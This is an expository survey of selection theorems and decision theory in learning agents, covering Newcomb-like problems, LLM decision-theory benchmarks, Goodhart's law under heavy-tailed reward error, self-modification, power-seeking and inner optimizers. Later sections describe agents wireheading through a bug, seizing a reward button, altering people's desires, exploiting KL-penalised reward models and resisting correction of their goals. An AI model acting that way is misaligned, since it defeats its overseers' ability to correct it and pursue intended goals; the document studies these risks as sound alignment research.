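- the chance that the agent takes an action with (nearly) the highest Q-value approaches 1;
- if its policy converges, its Q-values converge to the true values of the actions under that policy.

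They prove that any policy it converges to must then be ratifiable, meaning that every action the policy takes is best given that the agent follows that policy. If some other action did better, the agent's estimates would eventually reflect this, and it would start taking that action instead. Standard algorithms such as Q-learning and SARSA satisfy the second assumption if they store a separate value for each action, never stop exploring and use suitable learning rates, and if small changes in the policy cause only small changes in the environment.

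Linsefors offered the result as a selection theorem in the comments on johnswentworth's program post, and johnswentworth agreed that it definitely was one. Unlike the coherence theorems, which only describe what the best agents look like, the result covers an actual learning process.

A ratifiable policy can be bad. Suppose the agent plays a game with another player who follows the same policy. If they both choose A they get 2 points each, if they both choose B they get 1 each, and otherwise they get nothing. Always choosing A is ratifiable, but so is always choosing B, because a player whose partner always chooses B can't do better by choosing A. Choosing A a third of the time is also ratifiable, and averages only two thirds of a point. In symmetric games like this, the ratifiable policies are exactly those that form a Nash equilibrium when both players use them. So in a prisoner's dilemma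 against a copy of itself, the agent's only ratifiable policy is to defect.

The result also depends on exploration. If the agent stops trying some actions, its estimates for them can stay wrong forever. Bell and colleagues can then show only that the actions it still takes are equally good. Any policy that always takes the same action meets this condition, so an agent could keep one-boxing in Newcomb's problem because it never tries two-boxing.

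### Actions and policies in Newcomb's problem

Let p be the agent's chance of taking one box, and suppose the predictor knows p but not what the agent will do this time. It fills the opaque box with probability p. One-boxing then brings $1,000,000p on average, and two-boxing brings $1,000 more. Since the agent one-boxes with probability p, its average return is

p × 1,000,000p + (1 − p)(1,000,000p + 1,000) = 1,000 + 999,000p.

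| Chance of one-boxing | Average from one-boxing | Average from two-boxing | Average return of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 10% | $100,000 | $101,000 | $100,900 |
| 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 | $500,500 |
| 90% | $900,000 | $901,000 | $900,100 |
| 100% | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 |

A learner whose estimates keep up with its current policy will find two-boxing $1,000 better at every p. As it two-boxes more often, the box is empty more often, but two-boxing still looks $1,000 better. The learner ends up at p = 0, earning $1,000 a round. This is the only ratifiable policy and the worst one in the table.

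Suppose a selection process runs many agents with different values of p and keeps the ones with the highest average return. It favours p = 1, because raising p by one percentage point costs an agent $10 a round by giving up the $1,000 more often, but gains it $10,000 because the box is full more often. The learner of action values responds only to the $10 loss, since it compares the two actions under the same policy.

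Albert and Heiner (2003), in *An Indirect-Evolution Approach to Newcomb's Problem*, similarly find that evolution favours one-boxers. Their model matches predictors with two types of player, and the predictors can observe a player's type. One type takes its own predictability into account and one-boxes, and the other ignores it and two-boxes. Albert and Heiner say a causal analysis shows that this result doesn't require unusual assumptions about causation.

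The result depends on what the predictor foresees as well as on the unit of selection. In most versions of Newcomb's problem, the predictor foresees the action with some fixed accuracy. Bell and colleagues point out that this is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, because the average reward then depends only on the action. With a 99 percent accurate predictor, a learner of action values would find that one-boxing yields $990,000 on average and two-boxing $11,000. This may explain why *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) found that standard algorithms learned the action with the highest expected utility in a version of Newcomb's problem. Bell and colleagues consider their own version, in which the predictor knows the probability of each action, more realistic for AI, because a program can choose pseudo-randomly while someone who has read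 its source code knows those probabilities.

A learner's memory matters too. Suppose an agent plays 100 rounds with p at 90 percent and another 100 with p at 10 percent. It one-boxes 90 times in the first period, averaging $900,000, and ten times in the second, averaging $100,000. Its overall average is $820,000 for one-boxing and $181,000 for two-boxing, although two-boxing averaged $1,000 more in each period. One-boxing looks better in the combined record because the agent did most of its one-boxing while the box was usually full.

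A learner that relies on lifetime averages can therefore avoid the slide to p = 0. Suppose it has mostly one-boxed so far, and it takes the action with the higher average 99 percent of the time and the other action 1 percent of the time. Each experiment with two-boxing earns about $1,000 more than one-boxing, so eventually two-boxing has the higher average and the learner switches. But the switch lowers p to 1 percent, and two-boxing then earns about $11,000 a round instead of $991,000. One such round cancels the gains from nearly a thousand experiments, so the learner soon switches back. It ends up one-boxing about 99 percent of the time.

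This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the agent's policy keeps jumping between the two actions and never converges. Bell and colleagues also show that if the long-run frequencies of such an agent's actions settle, every action with a positive frequency must earn the same when the agent takes it all the time. Constant one-boxing earns $1,000,000 a round and constant two-boxing earns $1,000, so one of them must have a long-run frequency of 100 percent, and their conditions allow it to be either.

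### Learners that never settle

In some environments no single action can win. In Death in Damascus, Death will visit either Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow, and the agent dies if it is in the same city. Death has predicted the agent's policy and goes wherever the agent is likely to be. If the agent usually stays in Damascus, it would do better to flee to Aleppo, but if it usually flees, it would do better to stay. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to choose each city half the time. Emmy's bet against an adversarial environment had the same solution.

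Many learners can't represent this policy. An epsilon-greedy agent usually takes whichever action currently looks best, with a small and shrinking chance of trying another. It never chooses the two cities equally often, so it can't converge. Softmax agents, which choose an action more often the higher its Q-value is, can do better. Bell and colleagues tested them on a version where Death sometimes spares people in Aleppo, so the best policy is to go there two thirds of the time. The agents reliably found this policy if they shifted towards the highest-valued action slowly enough.

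But even softmax agents sometimes fail to reach a ratifiable policy, although every environment that responds continuously to the policy has at least one. Bell and colleagues constructed an example with three actions in which the only ratifiable policy is to choose them equally often, but the rewards push the agent away when it gets close to this policy. They prove that under mild conditions the agent almost surely never converges.

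A more natural example is rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who copies the agent's probabilities, where a win adds 1 point and a loss subtracts 10. In five test runs, epsilon-greedy agents kept cycling between the moves, and each cycle took longer than the one before. Bell and colleagues think neither type of agent settles down in this game, but they haven't proved it.

### Paying when the coin lands tails

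Counterfactual mugging separates the two kinds of selection even more sharply. Let q be the chance that an agent pays when asked. It receives $10,000q on average if the coin lands heads and loses $100q on average if it lands tails, so its average return is

½ × 10,000q − ½ × 100q = 4,950q.

Selection among whole policies favours agents that always pay, which gain $4,950 a round on average. But a learner that assigns values to individual actions decides only when the coin lands tails. Paying then loses $100 and refusing loses nothing, so it learns to refuse.

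A long memory doesn't help in counterfactual mugging. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing and receiving the million can happen in the same round, so an agent that remembers enough might connect them. In counterfactual mugging, the reward for being willing to pay comes in rounds where nobody asks the agent to do anything, and every time the agent pays, it loses $100, whatever its policy was at the time.

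Alice would learn badly in the same way. When she holds a low card, she always does better by showing it, so if she learns action values, she ends up losing 50 cents a game. In a population of Alices whose opponents know their habits, selection would instead favour those who never show their cards.

This conclusion about whole policies assumes that the selection process averages over both results of the coin toss. If it compared only the agents whose coin had landed tails, those who refused to pay would end up $100 ahead of those who paid. What selection favours therefore depends on which occasions count towards the score, as well as on whether selection applies to actions or policies.

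### Doing what has worked before

Some researchers start from the learner's actual experience and don't assign rewards to actions it didn't take. In *Doing what has worked well in the past*, Oesterheld (2018) considers an agent that faces a series of Newcomb-like problems and takes whichever action has been followed by high rewards in similar problems, a rule psychologists call the law of effect. Oesterheld shows that the agent ends up following EDT, and calls the proof trivial. If people who take one box usually leave with a million, an agent that copies what has worked takes one box, without considering what caused the money to be there.

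This is compatible with the result about ratifiable policies because the two learners assign values to different things. Oesterheld's result belongs to a line of work in which, according to Bell and colleagues, the learner assigns values to policies, or to whatever the agent chooses. Their own learner selects a policy but assigns values to individual actions. If the predictor knows the policy, the action gives no further evidence about what is in the box, so comparing actions under a fixed policy leads to two-boxing.

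*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) proposes a standard of rationality for agents with limited computing power, based on learning from experience. In its motivating example, an agent chooses between a certain 50 cents and an option that pays $1 if the agent's program chooses the 50 cents, and nothing otherwise. The usual theory requires the agent to know everything that follows from its program and always take the better option. No agent can do both here, because if it is going to take the 50 cents, the other option is worth $1, and if it is going to take the other option, that option is worth nothing.

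They replace this theory with two requirements. The agent estimates its reward each round, and in the long run its average estimate must not exceed its average reward. It must also consider a set of hypotheses, each recommending an action and promising a reward. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent expects, the agent can keep rejecting it only if it keeps testing the hypothesis and the total reward from those tests falls further and further short of the total promised.

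When the five-and-ten problem is repeated many times, one hypothesis recommends the $10 bill and promises $10. An agent that usually takes the $5 can't expect $10 a round without overestimating, so the hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent expects. The agent therefore has to test the hypothesis by taking the $10 bill, and each test pays exactly $10. This leaves the agent no grounds to keep rejecting the hypothesis, so in the long run it takes the $10 almost every time. A false belief that the $10 brings nothing can't last, because these tests correct it.

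By the same reasoning, the agent learns to take the certain 50 cents, and to one-box when doing so guarantees the million. Oesterheld and colleagues say that their agents generally make the choices EDT prescribes in such problems. But the criterion is based on each choice's reward in the current round, so these agents would presumably refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging.

The agents can also be built through a kind of selection. Hypotheses bid in an auction for the right to make the next decision, and none can bid more than its current wealth. The winner pays its bid and collects the reward that follows, so hypotheses that bid more than they earn lose their wealth. Hypotheses also receive a small, shrinking allowance, which ensures that even those with little wealth eventually get another chance.

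This criterion doesn't always determine what the agent does. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that two such agents playing a game can converge to almost any pattern of play that gives each of them more than it could guarantee alone. Some standard learners must end up defecting in a prisoner's dilemma. These agents can learn to cooperate, but they can also settle into cooperating only occasionally.

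The source of the rewards can also matter. Oesterheld (2019) considers an agent that tries to maximize the score it gets from an overseer, who calculates the expected utility of its actions. The agent's behavior then depends on two decision theories, its own and the overseer's. Suppose the overseer must score the agent's choice in Newcomb's problem before anyone opens the box. An overseer who takes one-boxing as evidence of a full box will score it higher than two-boxing. If the overseer instead reasons causally, two-boxing will score $1,000 higher, and an agent trained on those scores may learn to two-box even if it initially favored EDT.

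### How language models answer

Language models learn from text that includes many arguments about Newcomb's problem, and most are then trained with reinforcement learning. Their answers therefore can't show what either kind of training would produce alone. According to *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, a December 2024 paper by Oesterheld and colleagues found that models that were better at decision theory, and more capable in general, were more likely to one-box. In June 2025, a user called jackmastermind found that every model he tried one-boxed. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* repeated the test with models from early 2026 and got the same result.

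The December 2024 questions became a benchmark called DTBench. Epoch AI describes it as 537 multiple-choice questions, most of them written by Oesterheld. Of the 537, 407 have objectively correct answers. The rest test attitudes, such as whether a model recommends one-boxing, and are not scored for accuracy.

The attitude questions separate EDT from CDT better than they separate EDT from updateless theories. *Opus 4.7 Part 1* notes that only a few of the questions involve cases like counterfactual mugging, where EDT and updateless theories disagree. A model that usually gives the EDT answer might therefore be updateless, or it might follow functional decision theory (FDT), under which an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs.

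*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* (2026) tests the effect of reinforcement learning more directly, by training the language model Kimi K2.6 on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. If both copies cooperate, each gets 1 point, and if both defect, each gets nothing. If only one defects, it gets 2 points and the other loses 1. In an early answer, the model reasoned that a copy with the same weights and instructions would make the same choice, and it cooperated.

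For each prompt, the experimenters sampled 16 answers and graded each by its average score against the others. They then reinforced the answers that scored above the group's average and discouraged those below it. If eight of the 16 cooperate, each cooperator meets the seven other cooperators and eight defectors, and averages about −0.07 points. Each defector meets eight cooperators and the seven other defectors, and averages about 1.07. Training therefore makes defection more likely. If all 16 cooperate they each get 1 point, and if all 16 defect they each get nothing, but neither result changes the model, because every grade equals the average. So training never rewards the model for being disposed to cooperate with itself.

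The effect extended beyond the game. After 70 training steps, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to answer that CDT is the correct decision theory. On the attitude questions in DTBench, 24 answers moved from the EDT side to the CDT side and two moved the other way. The model answered yes 18 times out of 20 when asked whether it is irrational to cooperate in a twin prisoner's dilemma, compared with none before training.

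This is good evidence that rewarding individual actions can change the theory a model endorses, but not that ordinary training does so. The researchers designed the environment to make the effect easy to observe, and they think production training is very unlikely to include anything so direct. Other multi-agent training might push models towards CDT much more weakly, and developers might easily override that push. For comparison, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred FDT in all 100 samples.

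One commenter also suggested that the model may associate CDT with defecting in anything called a prisoner's dilemma. It could then have learned to defect and adopted the CDT label without changing how it reasons about copies of itself. The commenter, who generally prefers FDT, thought FDT should probably recommend defecting in this training setup anyway.

### Whose counterfactual?

These results establish a good deal about which dispositions get reinforced, given a unit of selection and a rule for scoring it, but they don't establish which counterfactual is right. Someone might argue that selection among whole policies settles the matter in favour of one-boxing, since one-boxers end up richer. A defender of CDT can reply that the one-boxers only had better boxes to choose from, and that each of them would have got another $1,000 by taking both. The two sides agree about how much everybody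 earned but disagree about what a one-boxer *would* have earned by acting differently, which a record of earnings doesn't include.

The theorem about ratifiable policies passes one of the tests for a useful selection theorem, because it allows the environment to contain predictors of the agent. But it assumes an answer to the subproblem, because in Bell and colleagues' model the environment assigns a reward to every action under every policy, including actions the policy never takes. The definition of the environment therefore includes the reward a one-boxer would get for two-boxing. These counterfactual rewards also differ from the counterfactuals that Nayebi showed a capable agent needn't know, which depended on a hidden coin in the environment.

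Comparing whole policies requires a similar step, imagining the same problem with a different agent in it. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this already divides the universe into an agent and a world with an agent-shaped hole, "which is most of the work". Someone who designs or selects agents from outside can often make that division, but Emmy can't observe it from inside.

Oesterheld and colleagues come closest to avoiding counterfactuals, since their model doesn't specify a reward for actions the agent didn't take. They contrast this with earlier work on which program would perform best on a given machine, which leaves the decision to the agent's designer, who may run into the same paradoxes. But their agent must face similar choices repeatedly, and they guarantee sensible behaviour only in the long run. It can learn to take the $10 bill by picking it up many times. If it chooses only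 once, their theory gives it no reason to expect the $10 bill to be worth more than the $5 bill.

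## What do selection results say about delegating to a more capable agent?

People can't write their goals down exactly, so they train an AI system by keeping whatever scores well and hope that it will pursue those goals. This is a case of robust delegation, with the trained system as the successor. *Robust Delegation*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares the problem to royal succession and to setting up an organisation that won't lose sight of its purpose. The successor's task is also hard, like that of an adult trying to help a toddler achieve its goals. Depending on how the adult asks, the toddler may seem to want almost anything.

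Very little of the mathematics is about delegation. The theorems on Goodhart's law mostly concern choosing by a noisy score, and the main theorems on self-modification concern agents that already know what their modifications will do. Neither covers an agent that has to judge a successor it can't predict.

### Choosing by an imperfect score

Demski and Garrabrant expect the four forms of Goodhart's law to appear roughly in this order as optimization gets stronger: regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial.

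The regressional form is the simplest. Suppose each candidate system's score is its true value V plus an error X, where V and X are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. A system that scores 3 has an expected value of 1.5, because on average half of its score is error. A designer who treats the score as the value will overestimate the highest scorer on average, but should still pick it. The highest scorer of ten systems has an average value of about 1.1, and the highest scorer of a thousand about 2.3, compared with 0 for a system chosen at random.

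This changes if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. The table compares a standard normal error with one from Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, for which that probability falls roughly as 1/x³.

| Score | Expected value, normal error | Expected value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
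| 5 | 2.5 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.04 |

With the heavy-tailed error, a system that scores 100 has a lower expected value than one that scores 3. Only about one system in 10²³ has a true value above 10, but about one in a thousand has an error above 10. A system that scores 10 therefore almost certainly has an ordinary value and a large error. A normal error with the same variance would still give an expected value of 25 at a score of 100, so the larger spread of the heavy-tailed error doesn't explain the result.

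*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves the general result. If the error is independent of the value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average value of the systems that score above a threshold approaches the average value of all systems as the threshold rises, so very strong selection is no better than none. If the error is independent and has a light enough tail, the average value of the selected systems grows without limit, as long as the value itself has no upper limit.

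They also examine reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model to score well on a learned model of people's preferences. As a safeguard, developers often penalise the new model for moving too far from the original model's behaviour, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. But if the original model's rewards are heavy-tailed, a new policy can earn an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no divergence. Suppose the rewards follow the t-distribution from the table, and the new policy gives an answer with a reward above 1,000 once in every thousand answers. This raises the average reward by more than 1, while the divergence is only about 0.013 nats. Almost all the answers are the same as before, so the average value hardly changes.

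Light tails don't help enough if the error depends on the value. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, V is standard normal. Systems with a value between −1 and 1 have a normal error with a standard deviation of 2, and all others have no error. The score is unbiased for every value. But only about one system in a billion has a value above 6, while a system with a value of 1 can score 6 with an error of 2.5 standard deviations. The highest scorers therefore nearly all have values between −1 and 1. Kwa and colleagues give 0 as the limit of the highest scorers' average value. It should be 1, because systems with very high scores are mostly near the top of that range, but this is still low for unlimited selection.

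Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) study such dependence in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. If value and error are jointly normal, even if correlated, and value varies more than error, the expected value still rises in proportion to the score. They call this case benign, although score and value become almost uncorrelated among the top scorers. Dependence can also make selection worse than choosing at random, as in another of their examples, where the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest when the value is low. For one choice of the tail, the average value is 1 before selection and about 0.0001 among systems that score above 100.

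It isn't clear which case describes real training. Kwa and colleagues sampled scores from two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found the scores mostly consistent with light tails. These models are small by current standards, and a light-tailed reward suggests a light-tailed error but doesn't guarantee one. In an earlier experiment, Gao and colleagues found that optimizing hard against small reward models eventually made the true results worse. Light-tailed errors that are independent of the value wouldn't cause this, so Kwa and colleagues suspect the errors depend on the value.

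Two results from 2026 extend this work. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) considers best-of-n selection, in which a model generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. If the probability of a reward above x falls at least as fast as exp(−x^θ) for some positive θ, the selected answer's reward grows at most on the order of (log n)^(1/θ). The paper concludes that best-of-n avoids the severe failure that remains possible under a KL penalty. The condition allows some heavy tails, but not the t-distribution from the table. A limit on the reward doesn't guarantee that the true value improves.

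*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) comes closer to delegation because it considers how capable the successor is. Under its assumptions, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes an imperfect reward causes a catastrophe unless the reward function contains an astronomical amount of information about what people want. With less information, people can still benefit if they limit the agent's capabilities enough. The theorem assumes that the agent aims at the reward, but training that selects for high reward might produce an agent with some other aim.

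Another option is to select less strongly. Demski and Garrabrant discuss quantilizers, which choose at random from the top fraction f of the options in a trusted distribution. If the average error in that distribution is at most c, the expected overestimate of the chosen option is at most c/f. If c is 0.01, this bound is 0.1 for the top tenth and 10 for the top thousandth. Someone still has to supply the distribution and estimate c, and a quantilizer has no special reason to build a successor that quantilizes.

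### Trusting a successor you can't predict

A driver visiting a new city plans the route but not every turn of the wheel, trusting themselves to handle the details later. Vingean reflection requires the same kind of trust in a smarter successor. Classical Bayesian decision theory has trouble describing this trust because it assumes that an agent knows everything its beliefs imply, and such an agent could work out its successor's best policy in advance.

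Delegation also faces a logical problem, the Löbian obstacle. Suppose an agent acts only if it can prove that the action is safe, and wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. It can't check each of the successor's future proofs, so it needs to know that whatever the successor proves is true. If they use the same logic, the agent must be able to prove "if P is provable, then P" for every statement P. By Löb's theorem, which also caused the trouble in the five-and-ten problem, it could then prove every P, including the statement that a dangerous action is safe. An agent with consistent logic therefore can't justify its trust in this way. It could trust a successor that used a weaker logic, but then each generation could prove less than the last.

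An agent could instead trust its successors without justification, but this leads to the procrastination paradox, in which the agent may put off a task forever because a later self can always do it. Demski and Garrabrant wrote in 2019 that the results on Vingean reflection covered only limited decision procedures, such as accepting any option that is good enough.

A selection process avoids the Löbian obstacle because it doesn't need a proof. Larger brains evolved without any proof that they would be useful, and a developer can keep a system because it passed its tests. But passing a test is evidence only about situations like those in the test. A much more capable successor may act in situations the developer couldn't have tested or even understood.

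### Keeping goals through self-modification

An agent that can rewrite itself faces the delegation problem at every step. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that intelligent systems tend to preserve their goals, since they are more likely to achieve a goal if their future selves also pursue it. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues formalize this argument and find that it holds only for agents that evaluate the future in a certain way.

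In their example, an agent receives a reward for winning at chess. It plays through a text interface and discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that gives the maximum score to everything. They consider three agents:

- A hedonistic agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. It uses the bug, because everything will then seem perfect.
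- An ignorant agent doesn't realize that changing itself will change how it acts later. It is indifferent to the bug and might use it by accident.
- A realistic agent foresees how the change will affect its behaviour and judges the result by its *current* utility function. It leaves the bug alone, because its future self would play worse chess.

Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every later policy it adopts chooses actions that are just as good by the original utility function, in the situations the agent reaches. This can be a problem if the original goal was wrong, because the agent will resist attempts to correct it. If the agent was supposed to learn what people want over time, it may also rewrite itself to stop learning.

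This theorem is about ideal agents and doesn't show that selection favours the realistic kind. A process that scored chess games would discard an agent that rewrote its goal during the games, but not one that did so afterwards. Selection for survival alone might even favour a hedonistic agent, which Everitt and colleagues warn would, in the worst case, care only about staying alive to enjoy its perfect score.

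Small mistakes can also undo the guarantee. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, study an agent whose choices are initially within ε of the best possible expected utility. The agent receives between 0 and 1 units of utility at each step and discounts the future by a factor γ per step. By step t, self-modification can cost it up to

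min( ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1−γ) )

of the expected future utility available from that step.

Suppose γ is 0.99 and ε is 0.01, so that the most an agent can expect from any step onwards is 100. The possible loss is 0.01 at first, 0.027 after 100 steps and 1.5 after 500. After about 917 steps the agent can lose everything, because utility that far away is discounted to about a ten-thousandth of its value at the first step. An agent whose mistakes lose only 0.01 as measured at the first step could therefore choose a successor that eventually loses all the utility still available.

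Agents with slightly wrong knowledge are safer, provided they optimize perfectly. If the agent's utility function is off by at most 0.01 at each step, its loss in the same example can't exceed 2, however long it runs. The agent keeps judging its successors by nearly the right standard, so the misalignment doesn't grow.

Tětek and colleagues stress that these are worst cases and that an imperfect agent won't necessarily deteriorate. They don't model selection, but their result suggests that selecting for discounted reward would offer little protection against deterioration. Measured from the start, the discounted reward of an agent that will fail after 900 steps is almost as high as that of one that won't. Comparing agents over much longer periods could reveal the difference, but only by letting some of them fail.

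Both models are dualistic, and the agent modifies itself through special actions. Tětek and colleagues note that when an agent is part of its environment, it may be impossible to define which changes count as self-modification. If Emmy drops a wrench on her own circuits, for example, she has changed both herself and the world.

### What kind of thing are human values?

Even a successor that never changes its goals has to start with the right ones. If people reward an agent by pressing a button, a capable agent has a reason to seize the button. One solution is to make the agent judge its plans by its current estimate of what people want, so that a plan to seize the button scores badly. But the agent then needs to learn what people want, and it might find it easier to change their desires, for instance with a drug that makes them want only the drug. Demski and Garrabrant call for "stable pointers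 to what we value", which would let an agent refer to people's values without giving it a reason to tamper with them.

Wentworth thinks selection theorems could help by showing what kind of thing human values are. In the comments on his program post, he ranks this as their most important use, ahead of understanding agents that training produces by accident. Rohin Shah had asked how the theorems would lead to a solution to alignment. Wentworth replied that learning people's values from their behaviour requires further assumptions, and that some standard ones are wrong, such as the assumption that people have utility functions. Since natural selection produced human psychology, he hopes selection theorems will supply better assumptions.

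Charlie Steiner doubted that there is one right type to find. He asked what would stop him from modeling people as believing propositions in one case and as assigning probabilities in another. He also imagined one person who wants a ranking of actions and another who wants a utility function together with the world model it applies to, and asked how a selection theorem would settle their disagreement.

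Wentworth answered that both could start from the type that the theorems suggest and convert it into whatever they need. Steiner still expected people to choose an interface because it is useful, for example because it lets them compare how two models rate the same future. Wentworth objected that the system may not fit the interface. Suppose a model gives even odds that a quantity is near 0 or near 10. Someone who asks for a single estimate might get 5, even though the model assigns that value a very low probability.

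This example supports Wentworth's view that people can't choose a representation freely. But a ranking and a utility function can both describe the same preferences accurately, so the example doesn't show that selection determines a single representation. Nobody in the discussion offered a theorem that derives the type of human values. Even with such a theorem, people would still have to find out what they value and get a successor to care about it.

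### Actions that suit most goals

Alexander Turner and his co-authors proved power-seeking theorems that bear on what happens when a successor has the wrong goal. The theorems show that in environments with certain symmetries, the optimal policy for most goals keeps more options open. Suppose an agent can either shut down, or stay on and then choose one of three other final outcomes. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the one it wants most, staying on is optimal in three cases out of four. If staying on instead leads to a choice of 99 outcomes, staying on is optimal in 99 cases out of 100.

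Wentworth says these results are not selection theorems in themselves. They derive the best action for each given goal, whereas a selection theorem would have to establish something about which agents a process produces. Counting goals doesn't do this, because training doesn't pick goals at random. If training reliably produced agents that wanted to shut down when asked, it wouldn't matter how many other goals favour staying on.

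## When does selection produce an optimizer inside the selected system?

Of the four subproblems, subsystem alignment is the closest in form to a selection theorem. Selection theorems describe what a selection process tends to produce, and the worry about inner optimizers is that such a process may produce a system that contains a separate search for a different objective.

The outside view that Demski and Garrabrant criticize is also less of a problem here, because a developer who worries about an inner optimizer does stand outside the system and choose it by its score. An embedded agent that searches for good programs in its own head stands outside those programs in the same way.

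### Searching in training or at run time

The main argument that training produces inner optimizers comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. johnswentworth restates it in terms of optimization power, which counts how many times one must halve the set of possible strategies to reach a good one. Picking the best of 1,024 strategies takes ten halvings, or ten bits. Training can do part of this narrowing by settling on a design, and the design can do the rest when it runs. Choices made at run time can use what the system has just observed, while those fixed in training have to suit every environment the system may meet.

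Suppose a robot has to get through mazes. The correct route always has ten turns, each left or right, but it differs from maze to maze, and a map of the maze hangs at the entrance. If training fixes a single route, the robot solves one maze in 1,024. Training could instead store the right route for every map, which takes 10,240 bits. With forty turns, the list would fill about 5.5 terabytes, while a program that reads the map and looks for a path would hardly grow. So the more the mazes vary, the more selection favours the robot that searches.

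The argument requires that the mazes have different routes, since otherwise training could fix the route in advance. The robot must also learn something at run time about which maze it is in, or a search would have no information to use. There must be many mazes, because a list of routes for only a few would take little memory. Even when the mazes vary enormously, one simple rule may work in all of them. Alex Altair's *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024) gives the example of a maze without loops, where a robot can always reach the end by keeping to the left wall, without looking at the map or comparing routes.

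Selecting robots only for getting out of the maze could easily settle on the wall-follower, while selecting for speed would favour the robot with the map. Whether a search arises therefore depends on how demanding the score is and how varied the environments are, and the informal argument leaves open how much of either is enough. The Gooder Regulator theorem captures one part of the argument, the need to put off a decision until the relevant data arrive. Wentworth considers a full formalization a promising project that nobody has completed.

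### Selection and control

The wall-follower reliably gets to the exit, and a distinction Demski proposed in 2019 between selection and control helps in deciding whether that makes it an optimizer. A selection process can try many options, score each one and discard the failures. Evolution does this with organisms, and a chess program does it with the moves it considers. A control process acts on the world once and can't undo what it has done. A thermostat, for example, responds to the current reading and can't try the same evening at several temperatures to find the best one.

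Training is selection, but the robot in the maze is a controller because it has one body and makes one trip. A controller can still run a selection process inside itself if it has a model on which to try out the options, as the robot with the map does when it traces several routes before it moves. Emmy always gets only one attempt in the world, so she can only select among actions in her head.

*Risks from Learned Optimization* defines an optimizer by its internal search. Under this definition, the robot with the map is an optimizer and the wall-follower is not, although the two may escape from equally many mazes. A theorem that starts only from success rates can show that a system has control, but it needs a further premise to show that the system searches.

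The difference matters for safety because a system that searches can find a strategy that never appeared in training. The wall-follower might walk off a ledge if the left wall leads there, but anybody who knows the rule can foresee this.

### From behaviour to architecture

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) was an early work that separated what an agent does from how it does it. The agent function maps everything perceived so far to an action, and the agent program is whatever generates those actions. This separation allows for Brooks's view that a system can do the right thing without planning or reasoning. Garrabrant's question is whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture, which amounts to asking when we can infer something about the program from the function.

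A giant lookup table could behave like an agent by listing what the agent would do after every possible history. Garrabrant doesn't accept this as a direct counterexample to his conjecture, because producing the table may require something agent-like to work out the entries. His longer version of the conjecture allows the agent-like architecture to be in the program itself, in its causal history, or in the process that brought it to your attention.

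A reader replied with the example of the Sphex wasp, which repeats the same routine whenever it meets the same stimulus, and asked whether the wasp is an agent or only part of an extended agent that includes its ancestors and the places they lived. Garrabrant was inclined to make his definition broad enough to include evolution. He also suggested that evolution might not get much beyond wasp-like behaviour without producing an inner optimizer.

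This broad version is easier to believe, but it helps very little with subsystem alignment. Every trained network has gradient descent, a search with an objective, in its causal history. So the conjecture would be true of both a network that works like the wasp and one with a planner inside, which are the two cases a developer wants to tell apart.

johnswentworth (2022), in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, asks for something much stricter. The premise is that a system robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small range of states. The conclusion should be that the system very probably has a world model and a search process inside it, with the probability approaching 1 as the system gets larger or more powerful. Both must be real subsystems. The search process takes in a problem or goal and gives back a plan, and apart from noise, nothing else passes between it and the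 rest of the system. A proof of behavioural equivalence, like those of the coherence theorems, earns no credit.

Readers of *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* tried to find systems that steer without planning. One suggestion was a computer that waits 24 hours and then takes over many others using a prepared attack on the Linux kernel. The computer has no model or plan of its own. But the attack isn't robust, because it fails once somebody patches the flaw, whereas an agent could look for another one.

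Alex Flint's objection, in the top comment, is harder to answer. One agent might first model the world and then plan with the model. Flint describes a second agent that starts with some plan and keeps improving it by gradient descent as it goes through possible worlds. It never stores a model that represents its overall beliefs, but given enough time, it should arrive at the same plan as the first agent. If Flint is right, a theorem based only on the quality of plans can't show that the best agents keep modelling and planning separate.

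The tangled agent generally needs more computation, and Flint thinks it would be very interesting to show that the most efficient agents must separate the two. He imagines a computer that improves a fleet of simple robots by copying each day's best performers. It is hard to say where the model or the plans are in this process. To speed it up, the computer could learn from video to predict how well a robot with a given policy will perform, and then search for policies with good predictions. The computer would then have an obvious world model and an obvious search, both produced by pressure for speed. But this speed-up is one that a human engineer would choose, and Flint suspects that other processes could organize the same information quite differently.

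### Ruling out the lookup table

Altair's formalization tries to exclude lookup tables by limiting the length of a policy's description. A policy and an environment, each with its own internal state, exchange actions and observations. Every policy runs in every environment of some class for t steps. Selection then keeps the policies that fall short of ideal performance by at most some small amount and whose descriptions are within the length limit.

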